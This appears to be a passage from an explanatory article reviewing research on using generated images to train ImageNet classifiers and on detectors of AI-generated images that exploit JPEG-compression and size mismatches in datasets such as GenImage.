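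Azizi and colleagues tried twelve setups, and all of them improved, by between 0.29 and 1.78 points. Among the ResNets, the better the classifier already was, the less it gained. Accuracy fell to 73.70% when there were nine generated images for every photograph, although this drop didn't occur with images of 64 × 64 pixels.

Imagen was trained on a much larger collection before it was fine-tuned on ImageNet, so its images could add information that ImageNet lacked. Real images from a large collection might have done the same. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Burg and colleagues compared the two, using Stable Diffusion to generate images. Generated images and retrieved real images worked equally well when added to the full ImageNet training set.

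*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) rules out that benefit by using generators trained only on the classifier's own training images. Generated images helped most when classifiers could detect little difference between them and the real ones, and when the object classifier still had room to improve. Otherwise they helped little or did harm. Traditional augmentation of the real images achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps. A generator with no outside knowledge may therefore be an inefficient way to vary existing images.

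The case for generated images is stronger when photographs are scarce. *Beyond Objects* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of each class without tying the class to a background or pose. On three of four benchmarks, five photographs plus generated images trained a better classifier than ten photographs alone. But improving on five extra photographs is much easier than improving on the 139,000 aircraft images that Geng and colleagues retrieved.

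### Newer generators, lower scores

Generators have become much better at producing realistic pictures since Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find out whether they also produce better training data, Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025. With each one, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on photographs and on new images from the same generator. These are some of the results:

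| Source of training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

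The decline isn't as steady as the paper's abstract suggests, but none of the later generators matched Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers used the same low guidance setting for nearly all of them. This setting controls how closely an image follows its prompt, and other values might have suited the newer generators better.

The last column shows that the networks had no trouble learning from the newer generators' images. Those images were just too alike. Given only a class name, newer generators tend to produce one clear object in the middle of a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this partly by coverage. They represented every image by its CLIP embedding and calculated

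$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of real images with a generated image nearby}}{\text{number of real images}}.$$

If a generator's goldfish images all resemble the same 10 of 50 photographs, coverage is 20% no matter how many images it makes. Classifiers tended to do better on photographs when their training images had higher coverage.

Longer prompts raised both coverage and accuracy, especially with the newer generators, but hardly improved fine texture. The researchers had a language model describe the objects, background and camera angle in each real training image, then used the descriptions as prompts. This method requires having the real images, so one could train on those instead.

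Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, also found that an older generator worked best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 led to 59.2% accuracy, version 2.1 to 55.9% and XL to 52.8%. They kept version 1.5 and tried to get more varied images from it by using the classifier's own uncertainty. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ for image $x$, its uncertainty is the entropy

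$$H(x) = -\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x).$$

Whenever accuracy on real validation images stopped improving, they steered the generator towards images with higher entropy and added these to the training set. The school buses it generated early on had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes or appeared from unusual angles.

This worked better than generating everything in advance. An earlier method had reached 54% on ImageNet with 64 million images, and the new one reached 55.1% with 9.1 million. Photographs were still far better for recognising other photographs, but not for recognising drawings:

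| Test set | Trained on 1.3 million photographs | Trained on 9.1 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6% | 55.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 44.6% | 57.2% |

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues present the last two rows as good performance on unfamiliar kinds of image, but Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, which contains millions of renditions, and its output may include some too. Adamkiewicz and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion XL tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt is short. The advantage on drawings may therefore come from domain contamination that reached the classifier through the generator, much as LAION's renditions helped CLIP. Removing art-like pictures from the generated set and retraining would show how much they contributed.

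Generating a counterpart for each photograph should avoid the problem of sameness. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) did this for 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats, using recent generators including FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage 3.0. Networks could still usually distinguish the generated images from the photographs. However, classifiers that made more errors on one generator's images generally made more on photographs too, with $r^2$ as high as 0.92.

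These findings are compatible. The inequality from the section on dataset classification allows a classifier's accuracies on two distinguishable sets to differ widely, but doesn't require it. The study also showed that some classifiers do well on generated images and badly on photographs, which a developer who tested only on generated images wouldn't notice.

### Detectors that respond to compression

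GenImage, one of the largest collections for training detectors of generated images, pairs ImageNet's photographs with a similar number of images from eight generators. Grommelt and colleagues noticed that the photographs were JPEG files, mostly saved at quality 96, while the generated images were PNG files, which lose no detail. Format and label therefore coincided completely, as source and diagnosis did in some COVID-19 datasets. In five other detection datasets, the photographs had also been JPEG-compressed and the generated images had not, although one of these datasets stored everything as PNG.

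The images also differed in size. Each generator produced square images of a fixed size, from 128 pixels wide for BigGAN to 1,024 for Midjourney, while the photographs varied. Resizing them all to 224 pixels leaves different traces depending on the original size.

The researchers compressed the generated test images to find out whether detectors used the format. Even at quality 95, the detectors classified many of them as photographs. This could also have happened because compression destroyed the traces that a generator leaves, so the researchers ran a detector trained on Midjourney images on real portraits stored as PNG files. It classified 80.45% of the portraits as real before compression, 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real portraits have no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

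The researchers then trained new detectors on data without the mismatch. They first used only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. In a further experiment they also matched the sizes, which was practical only for the three generators that produce 512-pixel images: two versions of Stable Diffusion and a model called Wukong. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%:

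| Detector and test | Trained on original data | Trained on matched data | What they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, test images compressed at quality 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% | format |
| ResNet-50, test images compressed at quality 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% | format |
| ResNet-50, test images compressed at quality 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% | format |
| ResNet-50, all eight generators | 71.68% | 82.74% | format and size |
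| Swin-T, all eight generators | 74.09% | 85.83% | format and size |

Accuracy improved in the last two rows even though the matched training sets had less than a quarter as many images. But the researchers also changed how they cropped and resized images, and they compressed the PNG test files, so the gain of 11 to 12 points may not come entirely from the training data. Matching the format alone improved accuracy across generators only slightly when the researchers did not compress the test images further.

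The 71.68% is also odd because all eight test sets had the same mismatch, so a program that only checked for JPEG compression should have classified almost everything correctly. The detectors did so only for generators like the ones they had trained on. If they were right about 99% of the time for the three 512-pixel generators, they must have averaged about 55% for the other five. They had evidently learned something more specific than whether an image was compressed. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned to tell real compression marks from the imitations that generators produce, and that these imitations differ between generators.

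Shared preprocessing can also make a detector seem to generalise when it doesn't. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images did very well on Wukong images, which are the same size, but their accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points when the researchers matched image sizes in training.

Generators do leave traces of their own. In *What makes fake images detectable?*, Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers limited to small patches of an image to find out which regions reveal that an image is fake. Even when they trained a generator further to fool a classifier, some patches had detectable flaws. But compression also leaves marks in small patches, so this kind of detector, too, needs real and generated images that were processed the same way.

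### Test sets with matched files

Researchers have tried to control for format in newer evaluations. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs. In the uncompressed group, neither the real nor the generated images have been JPEG-compressed, so a detector can't use compression as a cue. However, the groups contain different photographs, so a difference in score between them may not be due to compression.

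*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses Synthbuster, a test set that stores both real and generated images uncompressed, and a version of GenImage with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images compressed to about the same quality. It also controls for content with test sets in which the generator worked from automatic descriptions of the real images. Matching compression alone leaves other differences in place. In GenImage, for example, the photographs come from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector might learn to distinguish the two collections by style, which networks can do even when all the images are real.

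The paper also tests detectors on images from Reddit, Facebook and X, using tags to identify the fakes. These images have been through the compression and resizing that a detector would face in use. But the researchers can't control what happened to each image before someone posted it, so format or size may again be linked to the label.

Detection is still possible when the files are matched, but detectors make many errors. Grommelt's best detector, a Swin-T trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 86.8% over GenImage's eight generators, all of which are now old. SimLBR still missed about a quarter of Chameleon's generated images after Pandey matched the sizes.
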